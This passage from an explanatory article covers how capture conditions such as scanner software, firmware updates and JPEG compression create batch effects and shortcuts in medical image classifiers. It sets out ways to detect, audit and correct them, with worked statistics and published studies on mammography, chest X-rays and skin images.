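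With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of changes in the disease rate and 89% of changes in the scanners. It needed more data when both changed at once. With 1,000 images, it recognised every such case in the retinal photographs, but only 77% in one chest X-ray collection and 79% in the mammograms.

It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients with the same disease rate. If a clinic began to see more women, the images would change but the disease rate might not, just as after an upgrade. Records of age and sex can help rule that out, as can a log of software versions. The image headers identified the cause in Grampian, but headers are not always enough. Soliman found two methods of CT reconstruction with the same header label, although four simple measurements of noise and sharpness could separate the resulting images almost perfectly.

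A phantom, an artificial object that imitates the body, avoids the difficulty because it never changes. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms for monitoring. If staff X-rayed one just before and just after an upgrade, any consistent difference would have to come from the machine. A phantom could show that the classifier's scores had changed, but clinics would still need images of real patients to set the new threshold, because an upgrade may affect some kinds of tissue differently from others.

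### Realigning scores without labels

Setting a new threshold usually requires images with known diagnoses. Grampian had so few cancer cases from the period after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply Kheiron with 35 extra ones. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of them Kheiron employees, developed a method that needs no diagnoses. They call it unsupervised prediction alignment and describe it in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*.

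The method replaces each new score with the old score of the same rank. Suppose that a score of 0.43 is higher than 87% of recent scores under the new software, and that a score of 0.27 was higher than 87% of scores under the old software. The program then changes 0.43 to 0.27, and the old threshold works again. The method assumes that the same share of people should exceed the threshold as before.

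On mammograms from a make of scanner new to the classifier, the alignment raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (a measure on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two other makes, the measure stayed almost the same, at about 0.60 and 0.64. The alignment restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms on those machines too, but any gain in sensitivity or specificity came with a roughly equal loss in the other.

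The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. This abruptly shifted the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and realignment based on the previous two weeks of images, about 500 cases, soon restored it. Of the published tests of the method, this is the closest to an update like Grampian's, but a simulated change to sharpness is simpler than a real upgrade.

The alignment gave good results with as few as 250 cases, and stable results with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. Even then it is approximate, because if 5% of people should exceed the threshold, the share in a random sample of 500 typically differs from 5% by about one percentage point. That error carries over to the realigned recall rate.

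The method fails in two situations. One is a change in the disease rate. If the rate rises, the program pushes the scores of the additional sick people back down. In screening, this effect is small. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, the share scoring above the threshold would rise by less than one percentage point, so the alignment would barely change. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, even a modest change in the disease rate could badly distort the scores.

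Realignment also fails when a change spoils the ranking of patients. It would repair the skin clinic's red cast but not a loss of telltale skin texture, because relabelling the scores cannot put the patients back in the right order. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend running the method alongside other monitoring and delaying the correction by a few days so that a person can first look for other causes.

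### What regulators ask

An automatic correction also raises a legal question, because it alters an approved medical device. Roschewitz and colleagues note that manufacturers would have to agree such changes with regulators beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications and can then make them without a new application. According to Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency completed its guidance on these plans in December 2024. A plan could in principle cover new thresholds for new scanner software, but the AI company would first have to learn of the upgrade, which usually comes from a different manufacturer.

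The FDA's broader recommendations on maintaining AI products in use are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a non-binding draft in mid-2026. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the draft addresses monitoring after release, since models may become less accurate over time.

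The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, gives hospitals more specific advice. It recommends that each practice test a program on local data, set standards for acceptable performance beforehand and monitor the results. It also recommends that physicians understand how the imaging protocol and the make of machine may affect the program. The document states that it is not a legal standard of care. The records it lists for each program include the version of the AI model but not the software version of the machines that supply the images. A hospital could therefore keep every listed record and still not know which upgrade preceded a jump in recalls.

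Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, propose a more direct safeguard. The hospital's AI platform would check every incoming image's acquisition settings against the limits the program was designed for, measure its noise and contrast, and raise an alert if they fell outside the permitted range. In Britain, people provide the main safeguard for now. Kelly and colleagues point out that the NHS screening programme requires two human readers and would have to change its guidelines before a program could replace one of them.

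## How can a batch effect be found before a model is trusted?

Monitoring can detect a batch effect only once a classifier is scoring new images, but developers can look for one earlier in the images they have collected and the classifier they have trained. The five tests below are ordered from least to most work. The first needs only the records that came with the images, and the last may need new photographs. Each test can miss a batch effect, and most can raise a false alarm.

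### Compare the labels with the records

The audit starts by tabulating the labels against each recorded capture condition, such as date, device, software version and site, and computing Cramér's V for each table. A value as high as the skin clinic's 0.70, or the estimated 0.96 for the Seoul autism study, would be a reason to stop before training a model.

When a record has many values, V can be large by chance, so it should be compared with a baseline. If the clinic tabulates its 1,000 labels against 100 separate dates, and the dates have nothing to do with the labels, chance would still produce a chi-squared of about 99 and a V of about √(99 / 1,000) = 0.31. Grouping the dates by month lowers this figure. Shuffling the labels a few hundred times and recalculating V each time shows how large a value chance produces in that collection.

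Separate tables can miss a combination of records that predicts the label. The auditor therefore also trains a small classifier, such as a random forest, on the file data (date, dimensions, compression tables, file size and any software name in the header) without the pixels. If it predicts held-out labels better than a rule that always picks the most common class, the history of the files is correlated with the label. File size is harder to interpret because a finely textured subject compresses less well than a smooth one, so diseased skin could produce larger files than healthy skin under identical conditions.

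Comparing labels with recorded capture conditions can miss a batch effect, because some conditions are never recorded. Few clinics log a new light bulb, and many websites strip the metadata from the pictures they host. A strong association between a label and a capture condition also does not always create a shortcut, because a network can use the condition only if it can be detected from the pixels.

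In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure both requirements. "Utility" is how much an attribute reveals about the label, and "detectability" is how well a program can infer the attribute from the image. They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, using malignant and benign as the labels.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
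|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the files rather than the patients. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. The program could still infer the original height and width after the team resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. From experiments with an artificial attribute, the team estimated that a classifier's AUROC could fall by about 0.2 in the worst case if it exploited a cue of this strength, even though the utilities look small. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports that it reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts.

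Datalab, a program from the company Cleanlab, automates a simpler check. It measures seven properties of every image, including darkness, blur, size and aspect ratio, and tries to predict the label from each property alone. Cleanlab's *Datalab Issue Types* defines each property's score as 1 minus the relative improvement in accuracy over always predicting the most common class. A score near 0 means the property alone is almost enough to predict the label, and by default Datalab warns about scores below 0.3.

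That default is lenient. In a collection with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a property that predicted the label with 85% accuracy would score

1 − (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30

A perfect indicator of the skin clinic's firmware could score at most 85%, which is exactly the threshold, so any weaker trace of the firmware would pass without a warning. An auditor can lower the threshold to catch weaker traces, but this causes more false alarms.

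In the company's own demonstration, *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*, Aditya and Snorrason darkened all the training pictures of chicken wings but none of the french fries. Darkness then scored 0.03. A classifier trained on these pictures was right about 50% of the time on a balanced set of normal pictures, no better than guessing, while one trained on unaltered pictures was right about 75% of the time. The darkening was easy to see, however, and none of the seven properties covers grain, compression settings or the pattern left by demosaicing.

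Datalab also tests whether the images that most resemble each other are closer together in the file order than random pairs are. In a collection stored by date, a positive result means that the images changed over time, although the cause may be the subjects rather than the camera. Shuffling the files beforehand removes this pattern, so Cleanlab advises against it.

### Tell the batches apart within one label

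The next test is whether a classifier can learn to identify an image's batch from its pixels. The auditor trains it on images that all have the same label, then repeats this with the other label. If the labels were mixed, the classifier could recognise the disease and guess the batch from that.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the statistics:

1. Take equal numbers of images from the two batches.
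2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to name the batch.
4. Measure its accuracy on the images set aside.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high.

If the batches do not differ, every answer is a coin toss. Accuracy on n held-out images then averages 50%, with

standard error = √(1 / (4n))

For 400 images, the standard error is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 58% is 0.08 / 0.025 = 3.2 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, and guessing would score that high less than once in a thousand tries. Anything above about 54% would be significant at the usual 5% level.

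A significant result means that the batches differ systematically, however slightly, but a non-significant one means little if the sample is small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 400 held-out images would detect a true accuracy of 58% about 94% of the time, but a true accuracy of 52% only about 20% of the time. Detecting 52% accuracy four times in five would take about 3,900 held-out images. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) explains that this kind of test suits small collections badly because the images used for training cannot count towards the result and because accuracy is a coarse measure.

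The skin clinic would face this limit because it has only 50 positive photographs from before the update. A balanced test on positives could therefore use at most 100 images. If the clinic held back half of them for testing, the standard error would be about 7 points, and accuracy would have to exceed 62% to count as evidence.

The formula also assumes that the held-out images are independent. Suppose the 400 images show 100 people, four pictures each, and the classifier tends to be right or wrong about all four. The test then has about 100 independent results, the standard error is 5 points, and 58% is only 1.6 standard errors above chance. An auditor should therefore count people instead of pictures when calculating the standard error. All of a person's pictures should also go in either the training set or the held-out set, because otherwise the classifier can identify the batch by recognising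 the person.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, ran a looser version of the test that did not hold the label fixed. They trained a network to tell two models of Hologic X-ray machine apart, using mammograms from a hospital in St. Louis and a British database, and it reached an AUROC of 0.978. The network may have done this partly by recognising the country, since 94% of the British screening examinations in the training set used the older model, compared with only about a third of the American ones.

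The team then gave a simple classifier the internal output of a network trained to find cancer, instead of the image. The classifier identified the machine with an AUROC of only 0.680. The cancer network had therefore discarded much of the difference between the machines, or at least stored it in a form that a simple classifier could not use. This second measurement is more informative about the cancer network, but even if its internal output contains information about the machine, its answers may not depend on that information.

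### Remove the subject

A third test is to hide the subject and train a new classifier on the rest of each image. If the classifier can still predict the label on held-out images, something other than the subject is correlated with the label. Noyan, for example, used eight pixels from the edges of leaf photographs.

Lior Shamir, a computer scientist at Kansas State University, has run the test with various colleagues since 2008, using blank patches of background that usually measure 20 by 20 pixels. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* collects some of the results. In Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits under varied lighting, a network identified the person from a corner patch with 87.8% accuracy, against 3.6% for guessing. In Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract, accuracy at identifying the class from a corner patch was 30.75%, against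 12.5% for guessing.

According to *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), the effect is stronger in collections photographed under controlled conditions than in those gathered from the web. Web pictures of one class come from thousands of cameras, whereas a studio often photographs each subject in a single session. The lamp and camera hardly vary within a session, so even a small difference between two sessions identifies the subject.

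A chest X-ray has little blank background to test, so Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the lungs. They resized each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the middle with a black square 300 pixels wide, and trained a network to identify which of four public collections it came from. For every pair of collections, the AUROC was between 0.928 and 0.999. Most early studies took all their COVID-19 images from one of these four, so a network that recognised the source could have predicted the label without using the lungs. After they evened out the contrast and trimmed the edges, the lowest AUROC was still 0.92, although the black square was smaller in that experiment.

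The result shows that the sources differ, but not that cameras or processing caused the difference, because the rim of each X-ray still contained shoulders and printed letters, and one collection contained only children. Tsue and colleagues isolated one such cue, the small printed markers that name the view, by deleting everything else from every mammogram, including the breast. A network trained on these nearly empty images predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.691 in the American data and 0.542 in the British data. A missing marker was itself a clue in the American data, where images without one were about twice as likely to show cancer.

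Hiding the subject also hides any capture trace that appears only there, such as sharpening halos along blood vessels. Maguolo and Nanni therefore describe their figures as a minimum. Masking can also make a batch effect look larger than it is, because a mask that follows the outline of a tumour reveals the tumour's shape, and a red object can tint the wall behind it. Using a mask of the same size and position in every picture keeps the shape hidden but does not remove the tint.

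Shamir's group has proposed an alternative for images without a usable background area. The whole image is filtered, for example with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail at each position. The network is then retrained on the filtered images. If accuracy falls, the network probably relied on the content. If accuracy stays the same or rises, the network may have relied on a capture trace. Accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on a collection of web photographs, stayed at 100% on COIL-20 (objects photographed on a turntable), and rose from 70% to 80% on a small set of Yale portraits.

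The evidence for this rule is thin. An accuracy of 100% cannot rise. The Yale set has only 165 photographs, with 15% of them kept for testing, so the ten-point gain amounts to two or three test photographs. Turntable objects may also survive filtering better than web photographs simply because they are easier to recognise.

### Hold out whole batches

The fourth test is to train the model on all but one site, period or device, score it on the one left out, and compare the result with the score from a random split. Holding out data in this way reduced the prediction of ancestry from tumour slides to chance.

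A large drop in score on a held-out batch means that part of what the network learned does not carry over to that batch. The network may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned the right features and met a distribution shift. A steady score is more reassuring, but only if the held-out batch does not repeat the same confounding. If every hospital photographs its patients in one room and its healthy volunteers in another, holding out one hospital will not show whether the network relies on the rooms. Each held-out batch also needs images with both labels, so the test cannot be used when every batch has only one label.

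Maguolo and Nanni had only one source of COVID-19 images, so they could hold out only the negative collections. They trained a network on two of the three negative collections and most of the COVID-19 images, then tested it on the third collection and the remaining COVID-19 images. The AUROC was 0.68 for one held-out collection and 0.62 for another. For the children's X-rays it was between 0.36 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

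An AUROC that low means the network tended to rank the children as more likely to have COVID-19 than the patients who had it. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the network had learned what the two negative collections looked like and classified everything else as COVID-19. Random splits would not have revealed this.

The number of batches limits how much the test can establish. An audit that holds out each of five hospitals in turn produces only five results, however many images each one supplied, and a sixth hospital may differ from all of them.

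With only two batches, the auditor can still divide the test images by whether the shortcut would give the correct label. Tsue and colleagues call the images where it would bias-aligned and the others bias-conflicting. In the skin clinic, the aligned group contains the late positives and the early negatives, and the conflicting group contains the early positives and the late negatives. A classifier that used only the firmware would have an AUROC of 1 on the aligned group, 0 on the conflicting group and 0.5 within either batch. A classifier that used only the skin should do about equally well on both groups and within each batch, unless the disease is easier to see in one batch.

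In the mammography test set, 31.4% of the British screening examinations showed cancer, but only 0.9% of the American ones did, because the British database was deliberately built to include many cancers. The network's AUROC was 0.367 higher for British cancers and healthy American women than for American cancers and healthy British women. Tsue and colleagues then retrained the network with cancers and healthy examinations drawn equally from the two countries, which cut the gap to 0.092.

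The same network shows why an audit should report each batch separately. Its AUROC was 0.838 on the American examinations and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on both together. In the combined set, about 77% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC consist of a British woman with cancer and a healthy American woman. The network generally gave British images higher scores, so it could rank many of these pairs correctly by recognising the country.

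### Cases and controls from different years

Confounding in a test set can distort a program's score even if the program never trained on those images. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* with three commercial programs for finding breast cancer. Their Swedish data covered 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of healthy women between 2008 and 2019, with a similar ratio in each year.

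The team then built two skewed sets, one with cases from the early years and controls from the late years, and the other with the reverse. (The article defines the early years as 2008–2010 in one place and 2008–2012 in another, and is similarly inconsistent about the late years.) For each set, the team chose the threshold at which a program would detect as many cancers as a pair of radiologists, then applied that threshold to the full data.

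| Set used to choose the threshold | AUROC on that set | Change in cancers detected in the full data | Change in false positive rate in the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cases, late controls | Too high | −2.7% to +1.1% | −13.3% to +5.9% |
| Late cases, early controls | Too low | +17.3% to +19.2% | +86.9% to +130% |

The changes are relative to a threshold chosen on the full data, and each range covers the three programs. A hospital that chose its threshold using late cases and early controls would find more cancers, but could call back about twice as many healthy women as planned.

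Schurz and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to differences in machine models and software versions between the two periods. But they list both among the factors they did not investigate, so this explanation is untested. The women, their cancers and the radiologists could also have changed over the decade.

Each threshold had to match a fixed rate of cancer detection, so it depended mostly on the scores of the cancer cases. The late cases led to a threshold that was too low because the programs gave those cancers lower scores. Either the newer machines produced lower scores or the later cancers were harder to see.

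The mix of machines makes the first explanation plausible. A newer GE model, the Senographe Pristina, was used for about 46% of the late cases' examinations and 41% of the late controls', but for none of the early examinations in either set. If the programs gave its images lower scores, the AUROC would rise when the late images were controls and fall when they were cases, as it did. The mix of manufacturers cannot be the reason, because on its own it should have raised the AUROC for late cases and early controls. Philips machines were used for about 41% of the late cases' examinations and almost none of the early controls', and the programs tended to score Philips images higher than GE images.

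In a separate experiment in the study, the team chose the threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images. The false positive rate rose by between 63% and 442%, depending on the program. The women were similar in age and breast density, but only one of the three regions used Philips machines. The effect of manufacturer therefore can't be separated from that of region, and local imaging settings could have contributed.

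Capture conditions probably caused much of the effect of the dates, but the study cannot show what share. Comparing healthy women's scores before and after each change of machine or software, as the Grampian researchers did for recall rates, would give a better estimate.

### Change the capture and keep the subject

The first four tests can only reveal associations. The fifth is an intervention in which the tester changes a picture's capture conditions but keeps its subject the same. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the letters on X-rays, and Ricker and colleagues did it by compressing test images.

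The auditor takes images from one batch, processes them as the other batch was processed, and counts how many answers change and in which direction. Suppose the skin clinic has raw files for 200 negative photographs from before the update and runs them through the new noise reduction. The classifier changes its answer on 30 of them, 24 from negative to positive and 6 from positive to negative. If the processing had no consistent effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so an average of 15 would go towards positive, with a standard error of √30 / 2, or 2.7. The observed 24 is 3.3 standard errors above that average, so the new processing shifts answers towards positive.

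This is direct evidence that the classifier's answers depend on the capture conditions. It does not show whether the classifier learned a shortcut, because the red cast also misled a classifier trained without confounding. Either way, the clinic would know not to use the classifier on photographs from the updated camera without a correction.

Clinics seldom have raw files, and device makers rarely publish their processing, so an auditor usually has to work from finished JPEGs. The auditor can blur or sharpen a JPEG further but cannot restore detail that noise reduction has removed, and saving the file again compresses it a second time. To control for part of this problem, the auditor can put the same pictures through the same steps using the settings of the batch they came from, and count only the changes beyond those this control produces.

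Photographing the same people with both devices avoids the need to imitate the difference between them. Each device should take at least two photographs of each person, because a classifier can label two shots from the same phone differently, as it did in the experiment by Cidon and colleagues. The rate at which labels disagree within each device is then the baseline for judging disagreement between devices. If the clinic has updated all its cameras, it needs to find one that still runs the old firmware.

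The intervention tests only the conditions that somebody thought to change. A classifier might be unaffected by the new noise reduction but depend on the lamp in the other room. The earlier tests can show which conditions correlate with the label and are therefore worth changing.

### Why heat maps and inspection are weak evidence

Heat maps expose some faults. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* describes a 2020 experiment in which Majeed and colleagues made heat maps for 13 networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays, 12 of them standard and one their own. In the examples they show, the networks seldom concentrated on the lungs and often relied on printed text or areas outside the body, which is good evidence of a shortcut.

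A heat map centred on the lungs would not have been equally good evidence that the networks were sound, for the same reason that the optic disc maps could not settle the Seoul result. In images such as tissue slides, where any part could be medically relevant, no highlighted area would look suspicious. Heat maps from many images can be combined only if the subjects line up, which they don't in photographs taken from different angles.

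People can miss a batch effect when they inspect the pictures by eye. The blank patches from Yale Faces B looked alike, yet a network could identify the person from them in most cases. A reviewer who finds no difference between two batches has ruled out obvious causes, such as a ruler that appears in only one batch, but not faint ones.

### When the batches differ in their subjects

A batch classifier responds to any difference between batches, including real differences between the people photographed. If a clinic photographed mostly students before an update and mostly pensioners afterward, the classifier could succeed by recognising wrinkles, and holding out one period would lower the score even if the camera had not changed.

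Matching can help show whether a classifier tells two batches apart by their subjects or by their capture conditions. The auditor selects people from each batch so that the two groups have the same distribution of age, sex and severity of disease, then repeats the test. If the classifier now does no better than chance, differences between the subjects probably explain its earlier success, provided the smaller sample was large enough to reveal a difference. The auditor can also test the classifier on patches of blank background. Wrinkles and other features of the subjects do not appear there, so success suggests a difference in capture conditions.

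The auditor can also measure how much the subjects vary when the camera stays the same, by splitting one batch at an arbitrary date and training a classifier to tell the halves apart. Suppose this classifier scores 55% on 400 held-out images, and the one trained to separate the batches from before and after the update scores 58% on another 400. The 3-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the update may have made the batches no easier to tell apart than ordinary patient turnover would.

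Not every detectable difference between images helps predict the label. In the collection of skin images that Drenkow and colleagues audited, a program could partly infer skin colour, but skin colour had a utility of 0.000, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis. A classifier may still work less well on some skin colours, and checking for that requires a separate test.

A real difference between groups of patients can also mislead a model. In the American data of Tsue and colleagues, 10.2% of diagnostic examinations showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of screening examinations, because the two kinds of examination serve different groups of women. A network could therefore score an image higher because it looks like a diagnostic examination, without detecting a tumour. When the team removed diagnostic examinations from the training data, the AUROC on American screening examinations rose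 from 0.861 to 0.882, but with only 102 cancers in that test set, the gain could be due to chance.

A thorough audit produces some false alarms because it includes many tests. If 20 unrelated properties each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests gives a stricter limit of 0.25% for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The accuracy of 58% on 400 images would still count as evidence under this limit, because luck would produce an accuracy that high only about 0.07% of the time.

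## How can photographs be collected and models trained so that the batch does not matter?

The surest protection is to photograph every class under the same mix of capture conditions. Each batch then contains healthy and sick people in the same proportions, so recognising the batch does not help a classifier predict the label. Corrections made after collection can weaken a batch effect, but if every batch contains only one label, nobody can tell from the photographs alone how large the correction should be.

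### Why design comes first

Suppose the skin clinic measures one property of each photograph, such as redness, and the measurements follow a simple model:

score = a + b(label) + c(batch)

The constant a is the typical score of healthy skin before the firmware update. The disease adds b, and the update adds c. The clinic has four photographs, with these scores:

| | Before the update | After the update |
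|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 and 12 | None |
| Sick | None | 19 and 21 |

The averages are 11 and 20, so a is 11 and b + c is 9. The disease could account for the whole difference (b = 9, c = 0), or the update could (b = 0, c = 9). The update could also have hidden part of a larger disease effect (b = 12, c = −3). All three fit the averages equally well, so statisticians would call b and c unidentifiable. Using four million photographs divided in the same way would give a more precise estimate of b + c but would not separate b from c.

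Suppose the clinic has one photograph of each combination of label and batch. Healthy skin scores 11 before the update and 15 after it, and sick skin scores 16 and 20. The disease adds 5 in both batches and the update adds 4 for both labels, so b = 5 and c = 4. Three of these photographs are enough to solve for a, b and c. The clinic can use the fourth to test the assumption that the update changes healthy and sick skin by the same amount.

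*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* reports the same problem in genetics, where laboratories sometimes process each treatment in its own batch. The paper describes this arrangement as extreme but not uncommon.

Partial confounding leaves b identifiable but makes the estimate less precise. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show how to calculate the loss. Each batch contributes

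1 / (1/positives + 1/negatives)

For the clinic's 1,000 photographs, this formula gives 44 before the update and 82 after it, or 126 in total. Applied to all 500 positives and 500 negatives at once, it gives 250. The clinic can therefore measure b only as precisely as it could with about 505 evenly mixed photographs. With two labels and two batches, the effective number of photographs is the actual number multiplied by 1 − V², where V is Cramér's V. A V of 0.70 cuts the effective number by about half. At the 0.96 estimated for the Seoul autism study, 1,890 photographs would be equivalent to fewer than 150 evenly mixed ones.

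### Collecting the photographs

If the clinic can photograph 20 people a day, it should book ten with the condition and ten without, and photograph them in random order. A software update between two days then affects both groups equally. The random order also protects against changes nobody notices during the day, such as a lamp warming up or a smudge on the lens. If the clinic has two cameras, each should photograph half of each group.

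Laboratories have more freedom in assigning samples to batches, because they often hold all their samples before measuring any. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* proposes dividing samples among batches using propensity scores, which use traits such as age to estimate how likely a sample is to belong to a particular group. The paper also cites a survey of nine large public datasets in which up to 99.5% of the measured features correlated with technical conditions.

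Using a single device is simpler, but it limits the number of people a study can include. *Image harmonization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for brain scans, adds that even with one device, differences arise from operators, imperfect hardware and upgrades during long studies. The clinic should therefore freeze the firmware while it collects photographs, as the Grampian service did during its 2023 study. If an update is unavoidable, staff should record the firmware version with every photograph and continue to photograph both groups afterward. A model meant for many devices still needs training photographs from many devices, with both labels represented on each device.

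**Raw files** let the clinic reprocess old photographs. Oala and colleagues report that most digital cameras, including phones, can supply them, but only two of the five phones in the 2020 experiment by Cidon and colleagues could. Programs can only estimate the raw readings from a finished picture, because processing discards information. If the clinic knows how a camera update will process images, it can also imitate that processing on its raw files and test the classifier on the results before installing the update.

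**A colour chart** is a card with patches of known colour. If a grey patch should read 0.50 in every channel but reads 0.545 in red after an update, dividing all the red values by 1.09 removes the colour cast. The chart cannot restore texture that noise reduction has erased, and adaptive phone software may treat the card and the skin differently. The clinic should include the chart in every photograph and crop it out before training, because if it appeared only beside sick skin, the model could learn to recognise the chart instead of the disease.

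### Photographing the same people twice

After an update, the clinic should also photograph some of the same people it photographed before. Suppose average redness varies by 15 levels between people but by only 2 levels between repeated photographs of one person. If the clinic photographs 20 people before the update and 20 different people after it, the estimate of c has a standard error of 4.7 levels. If it photographs the same 20 people both times, the standard error is 0.6. Matching that precision with different people would take about 1,100 in each group.

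Repeat photographs can make even a confounded collection usable. In the four-photograph example, suppose the healthy people return after the update and score 4 points higher than before. Then c is 4 and b must be 5, even though nobody photographed a sick person before the update. This works only if the update affects photographs of sick and healthy skin equally.

Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, used this approach for brain scans. Their main collection had 805 participants from nine Japanese sites, and more than 30% of its 35,778 measurements of brain connectivity differed significantly between sites. Both the scanners and the participants varied between sites, so the team also scanned nine healthy men at the original nine sites and three others, in 411 sessions. Differences between sites in these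 scans could not come from who took part.

Even with this unusually thorough design, subtracting the estimated scanner effects reduced the measurement bias by only 29%. All the autistic patients in the main collection also came from one site, so even with data from the travelling participants, the team could not separate the effect of autism from that site's selection of patients.

Hu and colleagues point out two further assumptions. The repeat scans must be taken close together in time, or the effects of ageing and illness will look like scanner effects. The people who travel must also resemble those who don't, but they may be younger or healthier.

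Without repeat photographs, a correction must compare different people, which is risky when the batches barely overlap. In *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) simulated a batch of mostly younger people and a batch of mostly older people. A standard correction extended each batch's trend to ages that batch hardly covered, and reversed the difference between the batches instead of removing it. To avoid such errors, their alternative uses only the ages that both batches cover and gives no answer when the overlap is too small. This discards data and cannot account for unrecorded differences.

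### Processing every file alike

If the clinic has raw files from before and after the update, it can process them all with the same software and settings. This removes differences in white balance, noise reduction, sharpening and compression, but not those caused by the lamp, lens, sensor or gain.

The direct evidence that a shared program helps is modest. In an experiment by Cidon and colleagues, it reduced the instability between two phones by only about a tenth. It should work better when a single camera is updated, because the sensor and lens stay the same, but the experiment did not test this.

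Developers more often have only finished files, which they can re-save with identical settings. This makes the file headers match and reduces the differences in the pixels, but the earlier compression can leave a trace. Suppose a first JPEG compression used a step size of 6, leaving pattern strengths near 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. Re-saving with a step size of 5 moves them to 0, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30. A picture compressed only once with a step size of 5 would also have some strengths at 15, so the gap there reveals the first compression.

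Barni, Bondi and colleagues (2017), in *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks to distinguish pictures JPEG-compressed once from those compressed twice. The networks performed well on patches of 64 by 64 pixels, including when cropping had shifted the block grid between compressions. They take pixel values as input rather than the JPEG data, so converting the pictures to PNG does not hide their compression history.

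Re-saving each picture with a randomly chosen setting, independent of its label, adds variation that can hide the traces of earlier compression. This partly worked in an experiment by Stojnić and colleagues with 22 JPEG settings. If the earlier compression differs sharply between the labels, though, a classifier may still be able to use some of those traces.

### Correcting measurements with ComBat

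Statistical harmonisation adjusts numbers extracted from the images, such as blood vessel widths or an encoder's output. The most widely used method, ComBat, comes from genetics. In the form that Hu and colleagues give, each measurement y follows

y = α + xβ + γ + δe

Here α is the overall average, and xβ is the effect of known traits such as age. The batch shifts the measurement by γ and multiplies the individual variation e by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates

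corrected y = (y − α − xβ − γ) / δ + α + xβ

Suppose the expected measurement for a person of a given age is 100, and new firmware adds 6 and makes the variation 1.5 times as large. ComBat corrects a reading of 115 to (115 − 100 − 6) / 1.5 + 100 = 106. Estimates from small batches are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each measurement's γ and δ towards the values typical of all the measurements in that batch.

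*Investigation of ComBat Harmonization on Radiomic and Deep Features* found that ComBat effectively removed differences between MRI scanners from both conventional measurements and a network's features. Hu and colleagues recommend ComBat and its variants for extracted measurements but think they are almost certainly inadequate for whole images. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) cites earlier recommendations of at least 20 or 30 people per site, depending on the kind of scan, and warns against treating the method as a "black box".

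Unbalanced batches cause two opposite problems. If the correction ignores the label, it can **erase a real difference**. Suppose disease adds 10 to a measurement and the clinic's update adds nothing. The later batch still has a higher average, because 82% of its people are sick, compared with 11% in the earlier batch. Subtracting each batch's average, the simplest correction, shrinks the difference between sick and healthy people from 10 to about 5. *TRAECR* (2025), which describes a tool for preparing PET scans, therefore advises users to include in the model any trait whose effect they want to keep.

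Including the label in the batch correction can **create false differences**. The correction estimates the batch effect from comparisons within each label, and any error in that estimate shifts all the measurements in a batch together. Because most of the sick people are in one batch, the error looks like an effect of disease. If a later analysis treats the corrected data as free of batch effects, its results will seem more certain than they are.

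Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on a multiple sclerosis drug and its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After a ComBat batch correction that preserved the treatment effect, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When the statistical comparison accounted for batch directly, only 11 did. Some of the others may be real differences that the second analysis missed, but ComBat also exaggerated the evidence of differences when the team applied the same procedure to random numbers. This persisted when they increased the random samples from 12 to 1,200, kept the same imbalance and added batch effects to some genes. In a more balanced experiment, 1,003 genes appeared to differ with ComBat and 377 without it.

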